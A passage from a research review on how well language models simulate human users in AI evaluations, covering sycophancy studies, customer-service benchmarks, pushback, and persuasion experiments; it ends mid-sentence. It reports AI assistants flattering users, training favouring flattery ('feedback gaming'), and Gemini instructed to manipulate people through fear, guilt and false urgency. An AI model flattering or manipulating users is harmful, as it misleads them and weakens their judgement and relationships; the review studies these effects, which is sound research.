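PRISM-X gives two different answers on sycophancy, depending on whether the stand-in is rating the assistant or talking to it.

GPT-4o and people showed similar preferences when ranking assistants. For people, each extra point of sycophancy raised an assistant's odds of being ranked best by 18%, after adjusting for length and other traits. For GPT-4o, the increase was almost identical in the judgement condition and somewhat higher, at about 32%, in the dynamic condition. The main text treats the dynamic condition as no different from people, but the appendix reports the difference as statistically significant. The two groups differed more clearly on relationship-seeking, which people rewarded but simulated users in the dynamic condition did not.

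As users, they behaved very differently. GPT-5.4 scored the users' messages as well, again from 1 to 10.

| Trait of the user's messages | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy towards the assistant | 1.18 | 3.41 |
| Relationship-seeking | 2.22 | 4.43 |
| Disclosing personal information | 2.54 | 3.93 |
| Repeating details from the persona | 1.36 | 3.62 |
| Sounding natural | 7.28 | 2.27 |

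Nine in ten people received the lowest possible sycophancy score. They rarely praised the assistant or agreed with it more than the conversation called for, while simulated users routinely did.

Part of this difference may come from the prompt, which told GPT-4o to reflect its character's traits and preferences while chatting. This could encourage repetition of them. In the prompt's only worked example, the user begins by asking the assistant about its favourite type of music and then shares their own taste, which counts as relationship-seeking under the study's definition. However, the prompt did not ask for flattery, and GPT-4o failed to produce the casual tone it did ask for.

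Simulated users also chose different subjects, favouring general policy debates such as universal basic income and remote work. Only people brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, or news from after GPT-4o's training. Simulated users resembled one another more than people did in every kind of conversation, and the gap was widest for emotional wellbeing, where people's conversations varied most. A study of therapy chatbots that relies on simulated users could therefore miss many of the situations real users would bring. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026), a smaller matched study, compared 30 people with GPT-4o and reported hints of bias and shallowness in both GPT-4o's writing and its judgements.

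### The assistants changed too

Both versions of the experiment used the same four assistants, but their replies scored higher with simulated users than with people, by 0.41 points on sycophancy, 0.85 on specificity and 1.25 on how readily they gave opinions. Kirk and colleagues attribute this partly to the way simulated users talk and the subjects they raise.

The 0.41-point increase in sycophancy from using simulated users instead of people is nearly as large as the 0.50-point increase from fine-tuning. If a developer tested an old model on people and a new one on simulated users, the new model could look much more sycophantic even if the two were identical. Testing both models on simulated users would avoid this, as long as the simulated users affect both equally.

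### Whether sycophancy spreads within a conversation

Kirk and colleagues also examined whether sycophancy from one side of a conversation leads to more from the other. They scored every message separately in conversations with at least three user messages, and used only the two fine-tuned models for this analysis.

A lagged regression predicts the sycophancy of a user's message from the user's previous message and the assistant's last reply. It includes the previous message because a user who was flattering a minute ago will probably be flattering now, whatever the assistant does, so checking only whether sycophantic users meet sycophantic assistants would be misleading. The weight on the assistant's reply shows how much it adds to the prediction from the user's previous message. A second regression does the same for the assistant's replies.

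For example, imagine two people whose previous messages were equally sycophantic, but one of them has just received a reply that scored 1 point higher. The regression predicts that this person's next message will score 0.057 points higher.

| Change predicted by a 1-point increase | With people | With simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's sycophancy → user's next message | +0.057 | +0.057 |
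| User's sycophancy → assistant's reply | +0.151 | −0.084 |
| Assistant's relationship-seeking → user's next message | +0.074 | −0.016 (not significant) |
| User's relationship-seeking → assistant's reply | +0.139 | −0.084 |

With people, more sycophancy from either the user or the assistant was followed by more from the other. With simulated users, more sycophancy from the assistant was again followed by more from the user, but the assistant became slightly less sycophantic when the user became more so. Relationship-seeking from either side was not followed by more from the other. The simulated users kept theirs high whatever the assistant did, and the assistants gradually showed less.

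The first row of the table shows effect fidelity without level fidelity. Simulated users were almost three times as sycophantic as people, but when the assistant became more sycophantic, both groups' sycophancy rose by the same amount.

People and assistants did escalate each other's sycophancy, but only weakly. A 1-point increase in the assistant's sycophancy predicts 0.057 points more from the user, which in turn predicts only about 0.009 points more in the assistant's next reply (0.057 × 0.151). An effect this small would matter only over much longer conversations, if it persisted.

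The regression also cannot show what caused the reversal. Most people's messages scored 1, so the human results mainly describe neutral users becoming slightly warm, while the simulated results describe already effusive users becoming more so. An assistant might respond warmly to a little praise but less warmly to heavy praise. If so, people who flattered the assistant as heavily as GPT-4o did might have produced the same negative figure.

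### Customers in four countries

The two customer-service studies measured a more concrete outcome, whether the assistant completed the task. Both used τ-bench, a test in which an assistant changes a customer's orders or bookings by editing a database. A language model normally plays the customer, following written instructions. The assistant succeeds if the database ends up exactly as it should and the customer gets any information they asked for.

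In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customer with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. GPT-4o was the assistant throughout. The researchers first ran the 115 retail tasks five times each with GPT-4o also playing the customer. They then chose 18 tasks, three for each number of successful runs from zero to five, and gave each participant four of them.

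By design, the assistant's average success rate with simulated customers on these 18 tasks was 50%. With Americans it was 45.2%. The averages were close because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. On tasks where the assistant had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8% of Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded with simulated customers three times out of five, it succeeded with only 39.0% of Americans. The absolute gap averaged 15.1 points across all six levels. Seshadri and colleagues call this average the calibration error.

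The researchers conclude that simulated customers make hard tasks look too hard and moderate ones too easy. Some of this pattern would appear even if simulated customers were perfect, because five runs are too few to measure difficulty well. A task with a true success rate of 20% has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row (0.8⁵), which would have placed it at 0%. Rerunning such tasks with the same simulated customer would also have produced some successes. When the researchers reran the tasks with a less polite simulated customer, 11 of the 18 moved to a different difficulty level. They attribute this to the prompt, but chance alone could have moved many of them, because a task with a true success rate of 60% has only a 35% chance of succeeding exactly three times out of five.

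Chance in the difficulty levels cannot explain the differences between groups, because everyone worked from the same 18 tasks.

| Participants | Assistant's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| White Americans who mainly speak Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| Black Americans who mainly speak African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| Indians aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
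| Nigerians aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |
| Kenyans aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |

The gap between the two American groups remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% versus 33.4%, although one of the two groups in that age range had only 22 members. The study cannot separate dialect from other differences between Black and white participants. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

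A single simulated customer cannot match groups that get such different results from the same assistant. Giving it an identity did not reliably fix this. Adding a local name and city reduced the calibration error by 7.9 points for Indians but increased it by 8.6 points for Kenyans.

The assistant's success rate also depended on which model simulated the customer. Across all 115 retail tasks, GPT-4o as the assistant succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Changing the simulator between two tests could therefore raise an unchanged assistant's score by almost 9 points. The researchers could not rule out that part of the gap arose because the benchmark was in Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data.

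Conversations with simulated customers also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the assistant alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers and 24% of those with people. With people, the customer was usually responsible, often because they misunderstood something or followed only part of the instructions.

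### Thirty-one simulators compared with 451 people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* covers more tasks and far more simulators. In this study, 451 Americans completed all 165 τ-bench retail and air travel tasks between them, with three people doing each task. Thirty-one language models then played the same customers. GPT-5.2 was the assistant for both the people and the models.

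The researchers created a User-Sim Index to summarise the results. It runs from 0 to 100 and is the average of six scores. Four compare simulated and human customers on style, how they share information, how they ask for clarification, and how they react when something goes wrong. The fifth is based on calibration error, and the sixth on how closely the simulator's ratings of the assistant match people's.

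Each behaviour score comes from counts. For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained polite wording, compared with 15.3% of people's. The formula doubles the smaller percentage and divides the result by the sum of the two, which gives a score of 48 out of 100.

Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and GPT-4o scored 71.2. Outside the GPT family, more capable models were not reliably better at imitating customers.

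The most consistent problem was that simulated customers were too easy to help. They gave details early, wrote in full sentences and stayed polite. When an assistant asked for identification, one person typed only a name and postcode, while GPT-4o, playing the customer, replied in two sentences and mentioned that it had forgotten the order number. The simulated conversation took three turns and the human one took eight. The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

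Simulators also rated the experience more generously than people did. GPT-5.1, which the researchers examined closely, rated the assistant's human-likeness higher than people did by 55% of the scale, and its overall performance higher by 18%. But it was slightly stricter than people about whether the task had been completed.

Of the conversations that the benchmark counted as failures, people considered 70.6% successful. The researchers see this as a weakness of the benchmark, which requires an exact match and can reject acceptable solutions. But because customers could not check the database, they may also have believed an assistant that had made a mistake, as real users might have believed the false bookings in the experiment by Williams and colleagues.

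The gap in behaviour may be larger than the index suggests. The researchers kept only human conversations that a GPT-5 judge considered serious attempts to play the customer. In a check on 51 conversations, the judge wrongly rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If it tended to reject people who were unusually brief or uncooperative, the remaining conversations would make people look more like simulated customers than they are. The participants were also following a script, and customers who have lost their own money may be less patient.

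### What simulated users are good for

PRISM-X supports using simulated users to rank assistants, at least when the differences are fairly large. The customer-service studies cannot confirm this, because each tested people with only one assistant. *AlpacaFarm* found that human and simulated raters ranked training methods similarly, but its simulated raters never talked to the assistant. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* recommends comparing many assistants in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check that the ranking holds.

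None of the three studies supports expecting a success rate, average rating or rate of sycophancy measured in simulation to match the figure for real users. Some simulated figures are too high and others too low, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct them. PRISM-X also gives little reason to trust a persona's prediction of what a particular person will prefer.

People and GPT-4o rewarded sycophancy to a similar degree, which is the most useful result for research on feedback gaming. A simulated rater that reads fixed conversations can therefore give a reasonable first indication of whether training will favour flattery. Experiments in which the stand-in also writes the user's messages are less reliable, because they begin with a user who is already flattering the assistant. Kirk and colleagues found that the assistant's response to such a user differed in direction from its response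 to people.

These conclusions might not hold for better stand-ins. Kirk and colleagues used a simple prompt with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and they say their results show the limits of a common method, not the best that simulation can achieve. Personas based on interviews, or models trained on human behaviour, might do better.

The larger customer-service study suggests that simulators won't improve automatically. The researchers used their findings to write a new prompt asking GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. On a test of 50 tasks, polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Four models that other teams had trained to imitate people or characters scored between 46.9 and 67.2, partly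 because they had trouble following the customer's instructions. A result for one simulator also may not apply to the next, as Huang found for pushback. Kirk and colleagues have released both their human and simulated data, so other researchers can test a newer simulated rater on the same conversations without recruiting anyone.

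## Simulated users compared with records of real conversations

The people in the customer-service studies followed a script, and most had nothing at stake. Logs of real conversations record what users do when the question is their own. A researcher can cut a logged conversation after one of the assistant's replies, have a stand-in write the user's next message, and compare it with what the user wrote.

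In this next-message comparison, the stand-in and the person respond to the same history, unlike in PRISM-X, where simulated users flattered the assistant and so changed its replies. But the method tests only one message at a time, so it misses errors that build up over a conversation. Each history also has only one real continuation, and another person might have written something different, so even a perfect stand-in would often fail to match it.

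In *Real or Robotic?*, Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested how well language models can simulate a user's next message in a conversation. Nine models read a user's first message and the chatbot's reply, then wrote the user's second message. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations between people and ChatGPT. Each model did this for 2,000 English conversations with 46 different prompts, which produced 828,000 simulated messages in total. The researchers compared these with the originals on 21 measures. Twelve people who had not written the originals tried the same task. The models matched the originals about as well as these people did in vocabulary, meaning and style, but less well in grammatical structure.

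Much of the mismatch therefore comes from the difficulty of guessing what a stranger will type, but the models' errors also had a pattern. The models did best when the real user wrote like a language model, politely and with few typos, so they are least reliable for users who are curt or rude.

### Pushback after a challenge

Huang used the method to test whether stand-ins react to disagreement. The main sample contained 855 WildChat conversations in which the assistant clearly challenged a position the user stated, and 922 in which it explicitly endorsed one. GPT-6 Luna wrote the simulated replies. A judge model labelled a message as pushback if the user doubted, disputed or rejected what the assistant said, or insisted on their own position.

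The stance gap is the change in the stand-in's pushback between the two conditions, minus the change in people's:

- People: 20.5% − 8.2% = 12.3 points
- GPT-6 Luna: 27.1% − 27.1% = 0 points
- Stance gap: 0 − 12.3 = −12.3 points

A gap of zero would mean perfect effect fidelity. Luna's gap has a 95% confidence interval of −17 to −8 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

Other simulators did better on this measure. People's own difference was about 12 points in each sample.

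| Simulator | Pushback after a challenge | After an endorsement | Stance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | −12 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | −4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | +5 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | +8 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | −5 points |

Sonnet's difference was fairly close to the human one, although Sonnet pushed back more than twice as often as people did. The Claude models replied to only about 200 conversations, so the estimates of their differences are imprecise, and Haiku's results do not clearly differ from either Luna's or people's.

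In 21.2% of its replies to a challenge, Luna said that the assistant had misread the request ("I meant ..."), compared with 5.7% for people. A Claude model that read 40 of these replies found that about half were insistence in other words. The size of the stance gap depends heavily on how pushback is defined. Counting 30% to 50% of these replies as pushback shrinks the gap to between −8 and −5 points, and counting all of them removes it.

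### Correctness instead of disagreement

Luna's pushback depended much more on whether the assistant was right. Huang used a model to judge whether each challenge was correct and whether each endorsed position was true.

| Assistant's reply | People pushed back | GPT-6 Luna pushed back |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge, judged correct | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenge, judged incorrect | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsement, judged correct | 7.2% | 16.2% |
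| Endorsement, judged incorrect | 12.2% | 58.1% |

The strangest result is in the last row, where the users had said something false and the assistant had agreed. Luna, playing the user, objected more than half the time. One user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, because crossing the edge takes forever and the hole evaporates first. The assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees the crossing. The real user repeated the argument, while Luna explained why it was wrong. In 20 conversations of this kind, Luna corrected the user's own claim in ten, and no real user did.

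This resembles the case of the simulated survey participants who knew the exact melting point of aluminium. A model that knows an answer has difficulty simulating a person who doesn't. Sol, Sonnet and Opus also pushed back more when the assistant was judged wrong, although they responded to disagreement too.

Huang had not planned this analysis in advance. The model that judged correctness also comes from the same family as Luna, so the "incorrect" label partly reflects that family's knowledge. When Claude Opus 5.5 judged about 150 challenges instead, Luna's pattern remained, at 25% versus 50%. But people's pushback also rose, from 14% to 27%, so people may care more about correctness than the table suggests.

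Huang tried two fixes. In the first, Huang showed Luna three real users' replies from similar conversations in which the assistant had taken the same stance. Luna's pushback rate fell to about 24%, closer to the human rate, but was still almost the same after challenges as after endorsements. Three random replies worked just as well, so the examples improved Luna's overall rate of pushback without teaching it to respond differently to the assistant's stance.

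The second fix was a prompt instructing Luna to use only knowledge the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed. The difference in pushback between challenges and endorsements rose to 12 points, compared with 10 for people in that sample. Nearly all of the improvement came from endorsements of false claims, where pushback fell from 56.6% to 41.3%. After incorrect challenges, it barely changed, from 53.7% to 52.0%. Luna had become less likely to argue against its own character, but it still checked the assistant's facts. The prompt also named the cue that the test measures, so Luna may simply have been following instructions.

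### How far the pushback results reach

The 12-point difference does not measure how much disagreement itself provokes people, because the assistant was not randomly assigned to challenge or endorse users. People who make contestable claims may be more argumentative to begin with. This matters less for judging the simulator, which was given the same conversations and should have reproduced the difference whatever caused it.

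Selection is a bigger problem. Huang used automatic rankings to find clear, explicit challenges and a different procedure to find endorsements. Within the largest batch from a single procedure, the gap was −8 points. In a random sample of 50 challenges, only 8% to 10% of users pushed back, so the 20.5% figure does not describe ordinary disagreements.

Language models also labelled the messages, and the main judge model identified only about 45% of the disagreements in a public dataset. Two alternative judges were each tested on 100 conversations. One found a gap between simulated and real users in the same direction, and the other found almost none. Until people label these messages, the evidence that simulators differ from one another is stronger than the evidence that any one of them differs from real users by a particular amount.

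### Users who rarely leave

The main comparison also leaves out people who never replied. People often stop replying to chatbots, and simulated users are especially bad at reproducing this. The models that Ivey and colleagues tested continued the conversation between 87.1% and 98.6% of the time, even though they had the option to stop. They predicted endings worse than a coin flip would. A model that almost never stops will miss most endings even if it stops only at the right times, but these models also stopped about equally often whether or not the person had.

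Language models prompted to act as users make conversations too long. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) reports an average of 4.31 turns for real WildChat users, compared with 7.85 and 8.62 for two kinds of prompted simulator. A limit on length lowered one simulator's average to 4.45. This corrects the average, but an instruction about length doesn't specify which users would have given up early.

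Training on real users' messages helps more. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, UserLM, on about 344,000 WildChat conversations, including where each one ended. On a measure that penalises both missed and false endings, UserLM scored 63.5 out of 100, while prompted models scored between 1 and 15. It also stayed in the user's role better. When the assistant said it did not know the answer to the user's quiz question and asked for help, GPT-4o, playing the user, tried to answer in 61% of cases, compared with 6% for UserLM.

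With UserLM as the user, a GPT-4o assistant solved 57.4% of maths and programming tasks, compared with 74.6% when GPT-4o played the user. The lower figure may be more realistic, but no people attempted these tasks for comparison. UserLM also often added its own requirements, such as a ban on certain built-in functions, which could have made the tasks harder than a real user would.

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared whole conversations by giving seven simulators the tasks from 1,000 real ones. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, and the six prompted simulators wrote between 309 and 2,102. The simulated users also gave much more positive feedback and revealed more about themselves. Adding a persona suited to the task made self-disclosure less realistic for all three models tested. UserLM came closest to real users on most measures,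 though some of the test conversations may have been in its training data.

In training experiments, a simulated user that never leaves removes the penalty a chatbot would face for annoying real people, who would stop talking to it. The chatbot can annoy the simulated user and still keep talking until it earns a good rating.

### Customers who did not buy

In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) studied chats between an AI sales agent and Chinese parents considering a matchmaking service for their adult children. Of 2,790 conversations, 793 ended in a verified payment. Chen cut off 374 of the conversations at up to three points each and had a Claude model write the parent's next message at each point. Another model rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

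Simulated messages showed more engagement than real ones, by 0.40 points for parents who did not buy and 0.09 points for those who did. Among non-buyers, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones, while serious consideration appeared in 21.9% of real messages and 40.1% of simulated ones. For example, where one parent had written "Busy", the simulator wrote "How much?"

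Chen concludes that the simulator fails specifically on people who will not buy, but a perfect simulator could produce the same pattern. Suppose two parents have had identical conversations so far. One will eventually buy and now asks about the price, which scores 3. The other will not buy and says "Busy", which scores 0. The best a simulator can do with only their shared history is to give each answer half the time, for an average score of 1.5. It will then look 1.5 points too engaged for the non-buyer and 1.5 points too reluctant for the buyer, because the eventual outcome contains information about each parent that is missing from the history.

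This also changes how to interpret Chen's attempted fix, which was to tell the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient. With that instruction, the simulator was 0.10 points too engaged for non-buyers and 0.19 points too reluctant for buyers, with an average error close to zero. Chen argues that the instruction merely moved the error from one group to the other. But the perfect simulator in the example would also show errors in opposite directions, so this result does not show that prompting cannot solve the problem.

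The original simulator's parents were on average 0.24 points too engaged, and this result does not depend on dividing people by outcome. The most useful finding for training does not depend on it either. After a sales pitch, 45.3% of real parents and 75.2% of simulated ones seemed to be considering the purchase. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5% and 4.7%. An agent trained on these simulated parents would probably learn to pitch too often, though Chen did not train one. Despite its title, the study measured reluctance and not how often people leave, because conversations were cut only at points where the real parent had replied.

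### What a user's own history adds

Simulated conversations usually start with no history, while many real users have been talking to the same assistant for months. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks, asking an average of 90 questions each. The researchers then gave this history to five models and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum whose members had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the person was in the wrong.

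The researchers included each history in the prompt either as the full chats or as a short memory profile that a model had extracted from them. For comparison, they also used unrelated ChatGPT-generated conversations of the same length that contained no details about any participant.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with unrelated synthetic chats | Change with the student's chats | Change with a memory profile |
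|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 points | +12 points | +45 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 points | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 points | +25 points | No significant change |

Claude Sonnet 4 became 2 points more sycophantic with the chats and 33 points more with a memory profile. GPT-5.1 did not change significantly with either.

For Gemini and GPT-4.1 Mini, unrelated text had nearly the same effect as the student's own chats, so most of the increase in sycophancy cannot come from knowing the user. A study of how a user's history affects sycophancy therefore needs an irrelevant history of equal length as a control. The larger effect of memory profiles could come from the profiles themselves, from the accompanying instruction to personalise the answer, or both.

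These estimates are less certain than they look in the table. The regression includes separate terms for men and liberals, so the estimated changes strictly apply to the eight participants who were neither, although Jain and colleagues found no significant differences between groups. They also excluded the cases where Llama produced gibberish, which were 38% of those with real histories and 55% of those with synthetic ones.

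The synthetic chats were filler, not imitations of the students, so the study doesn't show whether a simulated user's history would make an assistant as sycophantic as a real user's does. It does suggest that tests that start with a blank conversation can underestimate sycophancy, especially in products that keep a memory of their users.

### What sycophancy tests measure

A test of resistance to social pressure needs a user who objects even when the assistant is right. Suppose an assistant challenges 100 users and is right 80 times. At the rates Huang measured, people would object to about 15 of the correct challenges and 5 of the incorrect ones. Luna would object to about 17 and 10. The assistant should give in to a quarter of the human objections but to more than a third of Luna's. A test that used Luna and counted every change of mind as sycophancy would penalise an assistant for accepting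 valid corrections. A test that ignored the difference would partly measure fact-checking.

Some tests avoid this by fixing the user's position in the prompt. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) told a simulated user to hold a false belief, never concede, and bring a new argument each turn. Four commercial models endorsed the false belief in 25% to 51% of conversations within five turns, and in 65% to 97% within 25. The test puts real pressure on a correct answer, but few people would argue for that long, since WildChat conversations average about four turns. The figures therefore measure how much pressure a model can withstand rather than how often it gives in to ordinary users.

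*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte et al., 2026) used a shorter exchange of five user messages. Its sycophancy rules say that an assistant should keep its position when the user only insists, and change it when the user brings good evidence. A separate score measures how well the assistant acknowledges the user's feelings, circumstances and choices, so sympathy does not count as giving in. The simulated user follows a plan that specifies which arguments or pressure to use at each turn, so the test depends less on when the simulator would object by default. The researchers built each scenario twice and preferred the version on which another model had failed, so the failure rates in *FIGS* are not estimates for real users either.

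## Whether simulated people change their minds as people do

Manipulation researchers study whether an assistant can change a user's beliefs or choices, the reverse of a sycophancy test, in which a user tries to change the assistant's position. When a language model stands in for the user, the results depend on whether it responds to influence as a person would. Experiments on people show which responses it has to reproduce.

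### Manipulative tactics and their effects

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave their view of a public policy, divided money between a safe and a risky fund, or chose between two invented health supplements. About a third then read cards with arguments that favoured one side. The rest talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. In half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics. In the other half, they gave it the goal without any tactics and told it not to invent information or deceive anyone.

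The researchers counted how many of the model's replies contained at least one of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, or blaming an out-group. Separately, they measured the model's effect on people by recording whether they changed their view and whether they then acted on it, for instance by donating part of their bonus.

On public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a cue when it had instructions to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it had only the goal. The table shows how many of the people who started on the opposite side switched.

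| Topic | Read cards | Talked with a model that had only the goal | Talked with a model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On public policy, there were more than three times as many manipulative replies, but switching was only 3 points higher, a difference that chance could explain. Instructions to manipulate clearly made a difference on health, but the researchers counted manipulative cues only in the policy conversations. The evidence that manipulative behaviour can increase without a matching increase in its effects therefore comes mainly from one topic.

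People were less likely to move towards the model's side in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations where it maligned a group or cast doubt on sources such as the news. These correlations don't show which tactics work, because a model may appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective.

The counts are also uncertain because the language model that labelled the cues was 95% accurate on clear examples but agreed with human labels only 57% of the time on a set of harder ones. The comparison group read cards, so the higher switching rates on policy and finance may partly reflect the advantage of conversation over reading.

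Talking with the model changed people's opinions more readily than what they did with their money. On public policy, 15% of people who had talked with the model donated, compared with 12% of those who had read cards, a difference that could be due to chance. On finance, 62% and 60% invested their bonus after talking with the two versions of the model, compared with 52% after reading cards. Responses in India differed from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

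### What flattering advice does to people

An assistant with no hidden goal can still influence people by telling them that they are right. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people.

In the first experiment, 804 people imagined being someone in a conflict. The conflicts came from Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Participants then read an AI response that either endorsed the person's actions or agreed with the Reddit readers. In the second, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot.

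| Effect of sycophantic advice, on scales from 1 to 7 | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.46 |

People also trusted the sycophantic assistant more and were more willing to use it again. The effects held after the researchers adjusted for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI, so they were not limited to an especially vulnerable group. One possible reason is that the sycophantic assistant was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or that person's point of view.

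Both experiments compared two kinds of advice with each other, so they cannot show how much of the difference came from flattery hardening people's views and how much came from the other advice softening them. Participants reported what they intended to do, but the researchers did not check whether anyone apologised.

These results include human ratings of advice that flatters the user at someone else's expense, which the therapy-chatbot experiment by Williams and colleagues lacked. People gave higher ratings to advice that made them less willing to make amends. This harm is much milder than encouragement to gamble, but training on such ratings would favour advice that causes it.

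The effects on people's belief that they were in the right and on their willingness to repair the relationship were two to three times as large for imagined conflicts as for real ones. The experiments also differed in other ways, so the larger effects may have another cause. But a simulated person is always like someone imagining another person's conflict, with no relationship or self-image at stake.

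### Simulated readers of Reddit comments

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, compared how people changed their minds with how language models playing those people did. They asked 391 people in the UK about universal basic income, football penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs. On each topic, participants gave their stance on a five-point scale, read three Reddit comments, gave their stance again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. Six language models then played each participant. They received the person's demographics, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and initial stance, along with the same comments.

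Five of the six models had no clear overall bias in the final stances they predicted. But the overall distribution of human stances barely moved, so a model that repeated everyone's initial stance would also have shown little overall bias. The average error in predicting an individual's final stance ranged from 0.64 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.90 for Llama 3.3 70B, the one model with a clear bias.

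The models changed their stance more often than people did, but usually by less. Averages can hide this difference. If two people in ten move by three points and six simulated people in ten move by one, the average change is 0.6 points in both groups. A chatbot trained on the simulated people could earn steady rewards for shifting most of them slightly, and would learn little about what moves the few people who change a lot.

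The models also failed to predict which comments people found convincing. The correlation between a person's ranking and their stand-in's ranking averaged between −0.04 and 0.02. People disagreed widely about the comments, which makes their rankings hard to predict by any method, but each model tended to favour the same comments whichever person it was simulating.

The wording of the topic affected some models when it did not affect people. Half of the participants saw each statement reversed, for example that not everyone should receive a basic income. People's support for basic income fell by 0.43 points with one wording and 0.36 with the other. Gemini 3 Flash's support fell by 0.54 points when the statement was in favour and by 0.05 when it was against.

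The initial stance was the most important information the models received. When they had to guess it from the rest of the persona, they produced too few strong opinions, and all six then got the final stances wrong on average. Removing demographics and personality while keeping the real initial stance made no consistent difference in the three models tested. Pohl and colleagues therefore warn about simulations with many rounds. Each round starts from the beliefs the last one produced, so later rounds may not start from real opinions even if the first one does.

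### Simulated users of a debate forum

On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award it a "delta". Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used these awards to build 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had received a delta. Eight models played the person who wrote the post and judged whether each reply had changed their view.

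The models did only slightly better than chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.08 for GPT-4o mini to 0.18 for GPT-5.5. Because half of the replies had succeeded, these scores correspond to being right 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The models agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with people.

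How easily a model was persuaded depended heavily on the prompt. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite played the writer of the post, it accepted 84% of the replies that had persuaded the real writer and 75% of those that had not. When it was asked to predict, as an outside observer, whether each reply would change the writer's mind, it predicted success for only 24% and 17%. It distinguished the two kinds of reply about equally badly under both prompts. All eight models had lower persuasion rates when prompted as observers.

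Longer replies and replies with links more often persuaded both people and models. But people favoured replies that brought in new content, while models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. Chen and colleagues also conclude that models give too little weight to emotion, but that finding is less secure because only about 1% of the replies relied on emotion alone.

A missing delta does not always mean that a reply failed, because the writer may have changed their mind later in the discussion. The models also had no information about the writer beyond the post. The researchers did not ask other people to make the same predictions, so it is unclear how much better than 59% anyone could do.

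### A target that keeps track of its beliefs

In both comparisons, a language model had to decide directly what a person would think. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, instead built a target that stores its beliefs as numbers and updates them with a formula. Their system, PersuasionTrace, also records how people's beliefs change during a conversation by asking them for a rating from 0 to 100 after each of the persuader's messages.

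In one experiment, 84 people talked with GPT-5 about whether social media are making people stupid. About half barely changed their view, while the others changed theirs a lot early on and then moved partly back. Reactions therefore varied widely, but there may not be exactly two kinds of people, because the researchers set their method to find two groups.

Each simulated target was based on a Bayesian network, a set of beliefs linked by probabilities. For each of 27 debate topics, a language model wrote four beliefs that might lead someone to accept or reject the main claim. A second model estimated how likely each combination of beliefs was. Each target also had a particular susceptibility to logic, emotion or authority.

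After each message, the target updates its beliefs as follows:

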